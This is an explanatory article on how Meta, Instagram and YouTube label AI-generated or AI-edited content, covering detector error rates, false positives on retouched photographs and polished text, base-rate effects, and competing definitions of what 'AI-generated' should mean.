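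According to Meta's help page from earlier in the year, the notice in the Canva cases should have gone into the menu if the markers showed only that someone had edited the picture with AI. The label appeared on the post itself, which suggests either that Meta's systems classified the picture as AI-generated or that Meta had changed the rule. gen-ai.news lists misread metadata, an overly broad detector and poor coverage of outside tools as possible causes, and says the actual cause is unknown.

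If the users were right that they had used no generative AI, these were technical errors, unlike most of the cases people complained about in 2024. Some users may have been wrong, because an app can use a generative model without making that obvious. But if a detector was responsible, rewording the label or moving it to the menu would not fix the problem.

### Reach as a penalty, December 2026

Instagram's rule of 2 December 2026 makes the label compulsory for realistic AI content but exempts cartoons, other stylized work and minor edits. AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026) gives cropping, trimming and adjusting brightness as examples of edits that need no label even when AI does them.

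Those are easy cases. Most of the edits people argue about, such as removing a stranger from a beach or replacing a gray sky, fall between a crop and a generated scene. To apply the exemption, Instagram has to tell a minor edit from a major one, and a marker usually doesn't contain that information. Exempting every file whose marker shows AI editing would also exempt the protest photograph with the added gun, while exempting none would penalize retouched photographs again. The alternative is to judge the picture itself with a detector.

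Instagram penalizes a post when it detects AI content that requires a label and has none. It notifies the creator and stops showing the post on the Explore page, in suggested reels and among recommendations in the feed, although followers still see it (Faisal, 2026, *Instagram Cracks Down on Unlabeled AI Content*). Adding the label or winning a review lifts the restriction. An account that repeatedly breaks the rule can lose recommendations for its whole profile, including posts that never needed a label.

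The penalty corrects the weakness that Fstoppers had identified in voluntary labels, because creators can now lose recommendations for leaving the label off. It also makes false positives much more harmful. Suppose a photographer's typical picture gets 1,500 views from followers and 6,000 from recommendations. Under the old system, a wrong label misled some viewers but didn't reduce the 7,500 views. Now, a wrong finding that the photographer hid AI use cuts views to 1,500 until somebody corrects it.

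The photographer then has to either accept a false label that every viewer will see, which restores the picture's reach, or request a review, which defends the claim that the picture is real but reduces its reach until the review ends. For news pictures, the delay may be the deciding factor, because a correction restores very little once people have lost interest in the event. Someone who sells holiday prints may accept the label, but a photojournalist can't easily do that.

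The rule for repeat offenders adds a further risk because these errors aren't random. A photographer who uses the same camera, app and export settings every day may produce the same misleading signal every day. If each wrongly flagged post counts against the account, Instagram could mistake one repeated error for a habit of deception and remove the whole profile from recommendations. Successful reviews would prevent that only if Instagram erased the earlier findings and stopped making the same mistake with later files.

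Hutchinson expects more false positives, which seems right to the extent that Instagram now acts on more of its detections. How much harm they do will depend on how quickly and carefully Instagram reviews them. Dupré notes that Meta employees recently told *The Guardian* that the company's push toward automated moderation was a "mess". Meta maintains that its AI has been helpful.

Part of the December system addresses an old complaint. Instagram and its video app, Edits, have begun to warn creators before publication if a file contains signals of AI use, Sunnetci reported. In 2024, Souza and the others found out only from the label. The warning lets honest photographers check which tool left the signal, but it also gives deceivers time to take a screenshot that doesn't contain the signal.

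### YouTube's different answers

Like Meta, YouTube began labeling videos in 2024 based on creators' disclosures. Meta's menu rule depends on whether AI generated or edited the content, but under the system introduced in May 2026, YouTube considers whether the content is photorealistic and whether AI meaningfully altered it. These criteria determine whether the notice appears prominently (over the picture itself, for Shorts) or only in the expanded description.

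YouTube and Meta can treat the same content in opposite ways. YouTube puts the notice for a fully AI-generated cartoon in the description because nobody would take the cartoon for a recording. Under Meta's menu rule, a marker showing that AI created the cartoon would put a label on the post. If AI replaced the speaker's face in a real interview, YouTube would label the video prominently. On Instagram, a marker showing only that AI edited the video would put the notice in the menu, unless the creator complied with Meta's separate duty to declare altered video. YouTube's test better matches what viewers need to know, but it requires a judgment about meaning, which metadata cannot provide.

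YouTube also reduced the harm from mistaken labels. According to the company, a label alone doesn't change how YouTube recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. Creators can overrule the automatic detection themselves, whereas on Instagram they must ask for a review. This lets honest creators quickly remove a false label, but dishonest creators can presumably remove a correct one just as easily. YouTube's system is therefore better for photographers and filmmakers but weaker against deliberate deception.

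The permanent labels are the exception, and their reliability depends on the evidence behind them. YouTube knows when someone has used its own AI tools, but a label based on C2PA metadata depends on YouTube reading the record correctly. If its software read the source type but ignored the "opened" entry, an enhanced recording could get a label that its owner can't remove. It is unknown whether YouTube checks for this.

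### "Captured with a camera"

Both companies also have a label for the opposite case. YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice tells viewers that a creator used technology to verify a video's origin. YouTube says the creator must record with cameras, apps or software that attach secure C2PA metadata, and the metadata must show that nobody has altered the sound or pictures.

AiSeek reports that Instagram's label of the same name is looser and covers content verified as coming from a camera even after minor edits. This makes it more useful to photographers, few of whom publish unedited files. Instagram must again decide which edits are minor, but this time it has a signed record of the capture and may also have an entry for each later change.

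A photographer with such a record would have solid evidence in a dispute over an AI label. Souza could not have had one because film cameras don't sign their images, and most working photographers today are in nearly the same position. An ordinary picture on Instagram therefore has neither label, and viewers can't tell from that whether it is real.

### Nobody publishes the error rates

Neither Meta nor YouTube appears to have published an error rate for its AI labels, the number of creators who contest a label, or the share who succeed. Meta's figures for October 2024 cover only labeled items, views and taps. Even a 1 percent error rate among the labeled items on Instagram that month would have meant over 3 million mistakes in 29 days.

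Indicator's audits measured how often platforms failed to label AI-generated content. They can't show how often platforms label real photographs by mistake, because every item Indicator posted was AI-generated. Measuring that would require posting hundreds of genuine photographs with a known editing history to each platform, some untouched and others edited with common tools. PetaPixel's experiments in 2024 did this on a very small scale.

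Even a good audit of that kind would measure only what proportion of real photographs get a label. A viewer looking at a label wants to know how often labels are wrong. Working that out would also require knowing how many real and how many generated pictures people post, which only the platforms are in a position to estimate.

Appeals data would be easier to release but would need careful interpretation. On Instagram, photographers who accept a false label to get their reach back would not appear in the appeals, so a low number could mean either that the system makes few errors or that contesting them is too burdensome. YouTube's correction counts would overstate errors, because some creators who change a label will be removing a correct one.

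## When software judges the content itself

YouTube and Meta don't appear to publish error rates for their AI labels, so most of the evidence on how detectors fail comes from researchers who test them on content of known origin.

### From a score to a label

A detector gives an image or text a score, which is meant to be higher the more the content resembles AI output. Most detectors learn to do this from examples. Developers give a neural network many real photographs labeled 0 and many generated images labeled 1, and adjust it until its scores match the labels. Other detectors measure a single trait that the developers chose. Some text detectors measure how probable the words are according to a language model, since models tend to choose more probable words than people do.

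Images from many generators have an equivalent trait. These generators compose a picture in compressed form, and a component called an autoencoder turns the result into pixels. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) explains that a generated image barely changes when it passes through the same autoencoder again, whereas a real photograph changes more. A detector can therefore score an image by how little it changes. But the trace is specific to one exact version of the autoencoder. Pandey's method caught 94 to 100 percent of the images from four Stable Diffusion models with the right version, and 7 to 42 percent with nearly identical versions.

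To produce a label, the operator must also choose a threshold, the score above which content counts as AI. A high threshold misses more AI content, and a low one flags more real content. The score is neither a probability nor the share of the content that AI made. For each of twelve text detectors, Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, chose the threshold that best separated 300 human texts from 300 AI-generated ones. It was 0.03 for the commercial detector GPTZero and 0.90 for a research detector called RADAR, so GPTZero would label a text scoring 0.5 as AI and RADAR would label it human.

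The images used to set a detector's threshold can matter more than the choice of detector. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested twelve image detectors on up to 9,115 real smartphone photographs from the web. They set each threshold at the point where the detector misses AI images as often as it flags real ones, once using images from an older type of generator and once using a modern mix. With the threshold based on the older generator, a detector called UnivFD wrongly flagged only 0.2 percent of the phone photographs, but it caught almost none of the modern AI images. With the threshold based on the modern mix, it wrongly flagged 39.1 percent of the photographs.

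### Partly edited pictures

If a network is trained only on real photographs and wholly generated images, neither category fits a real street scene with one AI-generated car. The network's score for AI generation will depend on which features it learned. If it learned to detect traces of generation, the car alone may raise the score. If it learned to detect signs of a real photograph, the score may stay low because most of the scene is real.

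*Stay-Positive* (2025) tests detectors on 6,000 real images and groups of 300 photographs that AI had partly or fully repainted. It measures average precision, which is high when a detector rates the repainted pictures as more likely to be AI-generated than the real ones. Random scores would get about 5 percent with this mix. Corvi, a widely used detector, got 6 percent when AI had repainted half the picture and 83 percent when it had repainted all of it. A version trained to disregard the features of real photographs got 97 percent on the half-repainted pictures, so better training can correct part of the problem.

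Pal, Kruk and colleagues (2024) ran the largest early test of detectors on partial edits in *Semi-Truths*. They used AI to make about 1.47 million altered versions of 27,600 real images, either by changing one object or by following a revised description of the scene. They then ran six detectors, at their default settings, on a sample of 27,000 real and 60,000 edited images.

| Detector | Edited images flagged | Real images flagged |
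|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0% | 0% |
| CNNSpot | 0% | 0% |
| DIRE | 0% | 0% |
| CrossEfficientViT | 30% | 37% |
| DE-FAKE | 71% | 48% |
| UniversalFakeDetect | 87% | 66% |

Half of the detectors classified nearly every image as real. The others caught some edits but also flagged more than a third of the unedited photographs, and CrossEfficientViT flagged real images more often than edited ones. When the edited area was larger, UniversalFakeDetect did better, CrossEfficientViT did worse, and DE-FAKE changed little. When the edit turned an ear into an earring, UniversalFakeDetect flagged 97 percent of the pictures and CrossEfficientViT flagged 7 percent.

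These detectors are old now, but partial edits were still hard to detect in later tests. In *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025), Hive's detector identified 55 of 100 partly edited pictures. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) reports strong results when AI had changed more than half of the picture and weak results when it had changed less than a fifth. Most retouching changes less than a fifth of the picture.

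Some detectors do catch small edits, though not because they notice what changed. To separate the effect of the edit from that of the whole-picture rebuilding that many editing tools perform, Nebioglu and colleagues prepared different versions of the same photographs and ran the Corvi detector on them:

| Version of the photograph | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 1% |
| Passed through the autoencoder, nothing edited | 91% |
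| Edited with AI, whole picture rebuilt | 89% |
| As above, with the real object put back in the edited area | 88% |

The generated object made almost no difference. The detector was responding to the tool's rebuilding of the whole picture, so a photographer who used such a tool to remove one speck would probably get the same result as someone who used it to add a gun. An editing method that left the rest of the picture alone set off the detector only 10 percent of the time. The editing tools behind this collection and the one in *Stay-Positive* may also have treated the unedited area differently, which could explain why Corvi did so well here and so badly on the half-repainted pictures there.

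Small edits can also change what a photograph appears to prove. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detection systems, including general-purpose models such as Gemini, on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The collection pairs 20 edited pictures with their originals. For 17 of these pairs, most systems accepted both pictures as real. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront and reportedly submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems accepted the original and flagged the edit for that pair.

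The general-purpose models did best overall, partly because they could use more than the pixels. Their average catch rate fell by 45 percentage points on 12 posts when cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and the text describing the claim.

### Text polished by AI

Text has the same problem, and many more people have probably run into it, since spelling and style tools now use language models. Saha and Feizi took 300 texts that people wrote before language models were in wide use and had five models polish them to different degrees, producing 14,700 samples. Some changes were tiny. In one "extremely minor" revision of a diary-like blog post, GPT-4o added commas, marked film titles for italics and corrected "then" to "than".

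Most of the detectors wrongly flagged between 1 and 8 percent of the untouched texts. After the lightest polishing by Llama 2, an older model from Meta, the share flagged rose from 4 to 32 percent for ZeroGPT, from 0 to 43 percent for Pangram and from 7.5 to 65 percent for GPTZero. GLTR, a research tool, flagged 27 percent of texts in which GPT-4o was told to change 1 percent of the words.

More AI polishing did not reliably make detectors more likely to flag a text. A detector called RoBERTa-large flagged 48 percent of texts after minor polishing and 52 percent after major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1 percent of texts with 1 percent of the words changed, and 9.6 percent when the polishing model was told to change 75 percent. Detectors also flagged, on average, 45 percent of texts that Llama 2 had polished extremely lightly, compared with 25 to 32 percent for newer models. Two students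 who made equally small changes could therefore get different verdicts because one used an older model.

There are two reasons to read these numbers cautiously. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and those for Pangram (0.01) and GPTZero (0.03) were so low that even texts with very low scores counted as AI. The companies' own settings may flag fewer polished texts. The models also did not follow the editing instructions exactly. When asked to change 75 percent of the words, GPT-4o produced texts that differed from the originals by about 38 percent on a common measure of edit distance. The detectors may have appeared insensitive to heavy editing partly because the edits were lighter than intended.

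Saha and Feizi count these flags as false positives because a person wrote the texts. Whether that is right depends on what the label means, as with retouched photographs. If AI only corrected a typo in a person's essay, a detector that can only answer "human" or "AI" has to call the essay human or give it the same label as one written entirely by a machine.

### Real photographs that software has processed

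Detectors also mistakenly flag photographs made without generative AI. Pandey set every detector's threshold so that it would flag 5 percent of ordinary real photographs, then blurred real photographs slightly and saved them again as JPEG files. AEROBLADE, a detector based on the autoencoder trace, flagged 48 percent of the blurred pictures in one collection and 23 to 25 percent in two others. A real photograph normally loses fine detail in an autoencoder, but blurring has already removed that detail, so the autoencoder changes a blurred photograph as little as a generated image.

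Detectors trained on generated images flagged only 4 to 8 percent of the blurred photographs. The version of Pandey's own detector that compares a picture with its copy flagged 4 percent or less in all three collections, because its training included blurred photographs labeled as real. Without them, its rate on the first collection rose to 40 percent. Pandey did not test noise reduction, but it also smooths away fine detail, so a detector that mistakes softness for a sign of AI generation could wrongly flag those photographs too. An AI noise remover or upscaler that rebuilds the picture through an autoencoder could also trigger a detector, for the reason Nebioglu and colleagues found in their experiment.

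Phones complicate this further because they merge exposures and suppress noise with neural networks before the owner sees the picture. Keuper argued in an earlier position paper, *Deepfakes* (2025), that detectors do not cope with such images. In the paper's small test, most detectors had little trouble with the shrunken, compressed copies of iPhone photographs found on the web, but most were significantly less accurate on raw iPhone images.

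The larger test by von Stryk and Keuper only partly supports the argument. With thresholds set on modern AI images, the detectors wrongly flagged between 17 and 91 percent of the phone photographs, but heavier processing in the phone did not explain these errors. Only two of the twelve detectors flagged pictures from phones with heavy neural processing more often than pictures from phones with none, and four flagged them less often. But the heavy-processing phones in the collection all date from 2018 to 2020, and almost none of the pictures came from a phone released since. It is still unclear whether detectors mistake photographs from current phones for AI images more often.

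Platforms then process the pictures again, and their compression weakens the traces that detectors need. The dataset *TrueFake* (2025) therefore contains 60,000 real and generated images that its creators also posted to Facebook, X and Telegram. In Pandey's tests, the share of generated images that the trained detectors caught fell by 19 to 27 percentage points after one resize and a JPEG save, or after a mild blur. Uploading can thus make a fake harder to catch and, with some detectors, make a real photograph look more suspicious.

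### Adding a third answer, or finding the edit

One remedy is to give the detector more than two classes. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) describes a classifier that separates camera photographs from three kinds of altered or synthetic image. For text, several detectors, including GPTZero and the research system EditLens, now have a class for AI-edited or mixed writing.

A separate category for AI-edited text gives classifiers another way to make mistakes. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares classifiers on 1,000 texts of each kind. The better of two EditLens versions separated human from AI-generated text with 98.7 percent accuracy and human from AI-edited text with 93.1 percent, but edited from generated text with only 77.6 percent. Another method in the same test was better at separating edited from generated text, at 93.2 percent, but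 worse at separating human from edited text, at 69.8 percent.

A school or platform that treats a detector's "mixed" verdict as AI use gives up much of the benefit of a low false-positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports results for essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, so practically every flag was wrong. GPTZero's and Pangram's "AI" verdicts had very low false-positive rates. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident verdicts.

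Software could also report the degree of AI editing. Some detectors with two classes already capture this information. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes a detector trained only on human and machine text whose score still rose with the amount of AI editing, unlike the scores of most detectors that Saha and Feizi tested. Applying a threshold to such a score reduces it to yes or no and discards the information about degree.

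Detectors can also try to locate an edit, which would let a platform distinguish a repaired patch of wall from a changed face. *MixDetect* (2026) does this for text, word by word. Methods for images are still weak. When Nebioglu and colleagues trained networks to outline the AI-edited area, the overlap between the predicted and true areas stayed below 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Most methods for locating edits also assume that the user marked a region for the model to fill. In *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues built a collection of 231,000 pictures edited by written instruction, such as a request to replace an object, and they describe existing methods as ineffective on such edits.

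### How many of the labels are wrong

Even a good detector can put many of its labels on real content if most content is real. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 2 percent are AI-generated, and its detector catches 90 percent of the AI posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the real ones. It labels 18,000 of the 20,000 AI posts and 9,800 of the 980,000 real posts, so about 35 percent of its 27,800 labels are on real posts.

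The same detector gives very different results as the share of AI posts changes:

| AI share of 1,000,000 posts | AI posts labeled | Real posts labeled | Share of labels on real posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 69% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 30% | 270,000 | 7,000 | 2.5% |

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of labels that are correct: π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR). Here π is the share of content that is AI-generated, TPR is the share of AI content that the detector catches, and FPR is the share of real content that it flags. The first two entries in the table's last column mostly result from π being small.

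Accuracy measured in a laboratory doesn't depend on π. In a test with equal numbers of real and AI images, the detector in the example would be right 94.5 percent of the time, whatever the platform's users post. Accuracy on the platform itself would be no more helpful, because with 2 percent AI posts, the detector would judge 98.8 percent of posts correctly, but software that never labeled anything would be right about 98 percent of them. AUC, another common measure, is the chance that a random AI item scores higher than a random real one, and it doesn't depend on π either. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through an example of a defense against deceptive interactions whose alarms are right 47.6 percent of the time when 1 percent of interactions are attacks, and 8.3 percent when 0.1 percent are, with no change in AUC.

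The share of labels that are wrong depends partly on the mix of real and AI-generated pictures, and for a photographer the relevant mix may be that of a small community. If nearly everyone in a group of wildlife photographers posts real pictures, a larger share of the labels there will be wrong than on the platform as a whole, even if the detector is equally good everywhere. An instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" beside a student's essay has the same problem, because the chance that the flag is right depends on how many of the essays are AI-generated. For a detector that catches 95 percent of AI essays and flags 5 percent of human ones, *Who Wrote This?* (2026) calculates that a flag is right about 16 percent of the time if 1 percent of essays are AI-generated, and 95 percent of the time if half are.

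The laboratory figures for TPR and FPR may not hold on a platform either, partly because detectors can exploit accidental patterns in the test images. Pandey found that every real image in Chameleon, a popular collection of web images, is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A program that checked only the width could get a nearly perfect score. The detector UnivFD had a published AUC of 1.000, but von Stryk and Keuper measured 0.600 on a modern mix of images, and guessing would score 0.5.

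The example's 90 percent is also high for the images that fact-checkers deal with. In the test by Yu and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall balance. It caught 60 percent of the AI images, once they were cropped to the picture itself, and flagged 1.6 percent of the real photographs. At those rates, if 2 percent of posts were AI-generated, 56 percent of the labels would be on real posts. The 1.6 percent is only 10 of 638 photographs, so allowing for chance, the true figure could be from about 40 to 70 percent. The AI images in the collection were also unusually hard to detect, so a platform would probably catch more of the ordinary ones.

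Raising a detector's threshold to avoid wrong labels is useful only if the detector still catches enough AI content. When von Stryk and Keuper allowed their twelve detectors to flag 1 percent of the real images in the modern mix, the best caught 3.8 percent of the AI images.

Requiring two detectors to agree can work better if they make different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when capable language models did not yet exist. Two text detectors both flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. If two detectors like the one in the example had unrelated errors, both would flag only about 98 of the 980,000 real posts. Two image detectors that both mistake blur for a sign of AI generation would not give this protection. Combining detectors can also make results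 worse. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a combined system had a false-positive rate 9.4 times that of a single image detector. If 1 percent of images were AI-generated, 87 percent of the combined system's alerts would be wrong, against 43 percent for the single detector.

These calculations assume that every post is either real or AI-generated. Suppose that 5 percent of the 980,000 real posts are photographs that their owners edited with AI, and that the detector flags half of them, close to the rate at which Hive's detector caught partly edited pictures. The platform would then apply 51,810 labels: 18,000 to generated posts, 24,500 to edited photographs and 9,310 to photographs without any AI editing. The share of wrong labels would be 18 percent if edited photographs deserve the label and 65 percent if they don't.

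## What "AI-generated" could mean for an edited photograph

In that example, 18 percent of the labels are wrong if a photograph edited with AI should be labeled, and 65 percent are wrong if it should not. Two years after the first complaints about Instagram, a writer in Digital Camera World's *This optional Instagram “AI creator” label* was still asking how much AI use makes a picture AI-generated.

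Software has already heavily processed the original photograph, which complicates comparing it with the edited version to see what AI changed.

### Cameras already compute much of the picture

*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024) follows a digital photograph from the sensor to the editing program. A typical sensor measures only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera estimates the other two colors. In a 24-megapixel photograph, the sensor measures 24 million color values and the camera calculates the other 48 million. The camera also fills in faulty pixels, removes noise, corrects lens distortion, adjusts the colors to the light and sharpens edges. The camera's owner may not know that any of this happens.

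A phone can combine several exposures into one picture, either by merging a dark frame and a bright one so that both the sky and the shadows show detail, or by joining overlapping shots into a panorama. The parts of a panorama may be taken several seconds apart, so it can show a scene that never existed at any single moment, yet people rarely object.

Some Samsung phones go further when they recognize the moon. In March 2023 a Reddit user photographed a computer screen showing the moon and presented evidence that the phone had added lunar texture to the picture. Samsung confirmed within days that it used deep learning to improve moon photos. Meding and Sorge still think that such a picture of the real moon can count as authentic, because the moon's appearance hardly changes and the result is closer to what a person sees. They see a problem when the phone mistakes something else for the moon.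 Viewers may also assume that the phone rendered the rest of the picture equally well, and conclude that a blurred object beside the moon really has no features.

Best Take, a feature of Google's Pixel phones, takes a series of shots of a group and can replace one person's face with the same person's face from another shot, up to ten seconds away. Meding and Sorge reject the defense that the smile was real and happened at almost the same time, because a mood can change in ten seconds. Someone may have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke at that person's expense, and the merged picture would show that person enjoying it. Although panoramas also combine several shots, Meding and Sorge conclude that Best Take can produce a deep fake because it alters a chosen part of the picture and chooses that part for the facial expression.

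A photograph may contain generated detail before its owner opens any editing program. The camera in Google's Pixel 10 Pro runs a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, on pictures zoomed up to 100 times. According to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, this adds details "that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture on its own". Google's older zoom recovered real detail by comparing frames offset by less than a pixel, according to Android Authority. That site also showed eight versions of one person produced by the same diffusion algorithm, with slightly different eyes, eyebrows and hairlines. The eight faces would have matched if the details had come from the scene.

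Phone makers disagree about how far a photograph may depart from the scene. Jon McCormack, who runs camera software engineering at Apple, called a photograph "a personal celebration of something that really, actually happened" in an interview quoted in PetaPixel's *If You Care About Photography, Apple’s Approach Should Have You Cheering* (2024). Even this definition doesn't settle whether a Best Take picture counts as a photograph, since every smile in the picture happened but the group never looked that way.

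In September 2026 Apple announced a Reference Image mode for the iPhone 18 Pro. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the camera signs the pixel data immediately after capture, which gives the owner a fixed record of the sensor's output. Anyone could then compare a finished picture with that record. But ordinary processing changes nearly every pixel, so someone would still have to decide which differences matter.

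### Five tests on seven pictures

Suppose a photographer makes a different edit to each of five copies of a 24-megapixel picture of a town square. On the first, a non-generative AI tool removes noise from the whole picture. Generative Fill removes a speck 40 pixels across from the second and a passer-by 300 pixels wide and 900 pixels high from the third. On the fourth, Photoshop's Sky Replacement, which Adobe doesn't treat as generative, puts a new sky in the top 40 percent of the frame. On the fifth, a generative model adds a person who was never there, the same size as the passer-by.

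The photographer also has an old black-and-white picture of the square, which a generative model colorizes. A model made the seventh picture from a prompt asking for a photo of the square, without starting from a photograph.

The table applies five possible tests for an AI label to each picture. Bold marks results that most people would probably reject, judging by the disputes since 2024, though nobody has polled the public on these exact cases.

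| Picture | A generative model was used | At least a quarter of the pixels changed | AI was used and the result looks real | The edit changed the meaning | Viewers are likely to be misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removed | No label | **Label** | **Label** | No label | No label |
| Speck removed | **Label** | No label | **Label** | No label | No label |
| Passer-by removed | Label | No label | Label | Depends on who it was | Depends on the use |
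| Sky replaced | **No label** | Label | Label | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |
| Old photo colorized | Label | Label | Label | No label | Depends on the use |
| Person inserted | Label | **No label** | Label | Label | Label |
| Made from a prompt | Label | Label | Label | **No answer** | **Depends on the caption** |

Companies like the generative-model test because software can apply it without judging the picture. Samsung used a broader version when it announced in *When saving an AI-edited photo, can others recognize it as AI-edited* that it would watermark all images edited with AI. The stock-photo library Adobe Stock may be stricter. In the thread *Usage of some AI tools* (2025), an experienced member of Adobe's forum reads Adobe Stock's rules as requiring contributors to declare an entire image as generative AI if they used AI to create anything that wasn't in the original.

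The test depends on the tool rather than the result, so it can label real scenes as AI-generated and miss false ones. A photographer who adds the extra person by hand, using a cutout from another photograph, gets no label, although viewers see the same false scene. In an example from car advertising given by Fstoppers, a photograph of a real car in a real place gets Instagram's "AI info" label if the photographer retouches it with Photoshop's AI tools, but an image of a car and background rendered entirely with conventional computer graphics gets none.

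If the label depended on the share of pixels AI had changed, removing the speck would not require one, because the speck covers less than 0.01 percent of the picture. Software could measure that share, and *Who Shaped What?* (2026) describes an image editor that records which regions the user and the AI each shaped. But the passer-by and the inserted person each cover about 1.1 percent, so no threshold can separate removing a stranger from adding one. Noise removal changes almost every pixel, so it would require a label under almost any threshold.

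A more careful version would also measure how much each pixel changed. Meding and Sorge tried this with the root mean square difference, a common measure that squares the change in every color value, averages the squares and takes the square root. They altered one photograph in two ways, adding a pistol in one version and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in the other. Both versions differed from the original by 1.83, but only the pistol changed what the picture showed.

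Small, serious edits score low because the measure averages over the whole picture. If the inserted person differs from the background by 60 levels, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, throughout that 1.1 percent of the picture, the root mean square difference is 60 × √0.01125, or about 6.4. Brightening the whole picture by 6.4 levels, which few viewers would notice, gives the same score.

Testing whether an image looks real works well for excluding cartoons and unicorns. It helps little with edited photographs, because a retouched photograph is still mostly real and looks it. The test would also cover untouched photographs if it didn't require AI use.

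Viewers also cannot apply it by trying to spot the AI. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 165 people sorted real images from deliberately difficult Midjourney ones and were right 54 percent of the time. Edits may be even harder to spot. *CannyEdit* (2025) tested its own editing method by showing people pairs of pictures and asking which one AI had edited. General users picked the edited picture 49 percent of the time and experts 42 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. People who did badly on a screening test had already been excluded. For other editing methods the figures were 76 to 89 percent, so this result reflects the best method in the comparison. If "looks real" means "would fool a viewer", the label covers only skillful fakes, and which fakes those are changes with every new model.

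Asking whether the edit changed the meaning gives sensible answers for the speck and the inserted person, but meaning depends on what people use the picture for. Removing a passer-by from a holiday photo changes nothing important, while removing two parked vehicles from the storefront photograph described earlier made it false evidence that a fire hazard was gone. A new sky is harmless in a print for the living room but would mislead readers of a report about the weather. Even the speck could matter if it was a distant drone.

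Inserting a person isn't always deceptive either. The Add Me feature on Google's Pixel phones merges two shots so that the person who took the first one also appears in the group. The merged picture correctly shows who was there, though the whole group never stood together. The test can't be applied to the picture made from a prompt, because there is no earlier picture whose meaning could have changed.

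The remaining test, whether viewers are likely to be misled, comes closest to the reason people want labels, but it isn't specific to AI. The old photograph of Saddam Hussein's capture misled people who took the man for Maduro, so it would need a label under this test unless the rule also required AI use. The result also depends on the caption. The generated square misleads nobody when captioned "illustration", but posted as a travel tip it could send people looking for a fountain that doesn't exist. A platform that attaches the label to the file, so that it follows every copy, would have to decide before knowing how the next person will caption the picture.

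### Combining the tests

YouTube's disclosure rule combines the tests about realism, changed meaning and deception. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* exempts minor edits that are mainly aesthetic and don't mislead viewers "about what actually happened". Its examples of minor edits include beauty filters, color adjustment, background blur, sharpening and upscaling. Creators must declare extra AI footage of a surfer in Maui for a travel video, or a realistic tornado approaching a real city.

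If the seven pictures were video, this rule would give the expected answer for noise, the speck, the inserted person and the generated square, but it is less clear about the others. Replacing the sky alters footage of a real place, which creators must declare, but it can also be a purely aesthetic change, which they don't have to declare. The same conflict arises with the passer-by. YouTube exempts an AI backdrop that simulates a moving car, presumably because viewers don't care where the car was. The exemption for beauty filters is more doubtful, since they can change a real person's face in ways viewers may not notice.

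Another solution is to label only content that AI generated entirely. The music streaming service Deezer does this for tracks, and Andy Parsons of Adobe proposed something similar for images. This avoids every disputed case in the table except the photograph of a real square with a person inserted, which would go unlabeled.

For Google's Pixel 10 phones, Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, propose separating media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without it, rather than "AI" from "not AI". The phones therefore attach a record to untouched photos too. This leaves viewers, rather than Google, to decide which edits are serious, and Meta's figures suggest that few of them would open the record.

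### Labels about process and labels about harm

People disagree about the five tests largely because they disagree about what labels are for. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process-based labels, which explain how someone made a piece of content ("generated using artificial intelligence"), from harm-based labels, which warn that it "could mislead people". The tests about generative models and pixels suit process-based labels, and those about meaning and deception suit harm-based labels.

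The best argument for process labels extends the Oversight Board's point about bias. Whether someone used a generative model is a fact, so two moderators with opposite politics should reach the same answer. Some viewers share the Board's worry. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports on five online focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the European Union, half of whom were concerned about the power that labeling would give to a platform or authority.

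In *Something AI Should Tell You*, the philosopher Fisher (2024) argues for a general duty to label all synthetic content and says public platforms should enforce it. Fisher defines synthetic content as any media that generative AI produced. This plainly covers the generated square, but it is much less clear whether AI "produced" a photograph in which it replaced one speck.

The case for harm labels starts from the fear of deception, which is why people wanted labels at all. The MIT professor David Rand, who worked on both Epstein's and Wittenberg's studies, points out that much AI content misleads nobody, while a lot of misleading content is made without AI. The looped Biden clip is an example of misleading content made without AI. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* similarly argues that labels should reflect whether a change matters to the audience, not just describe it technically.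 The drawback is that someone has to judge each post together with its caption. Meta already had a label for high-risk content when the fake Haifa video spread, but didn't apply it.

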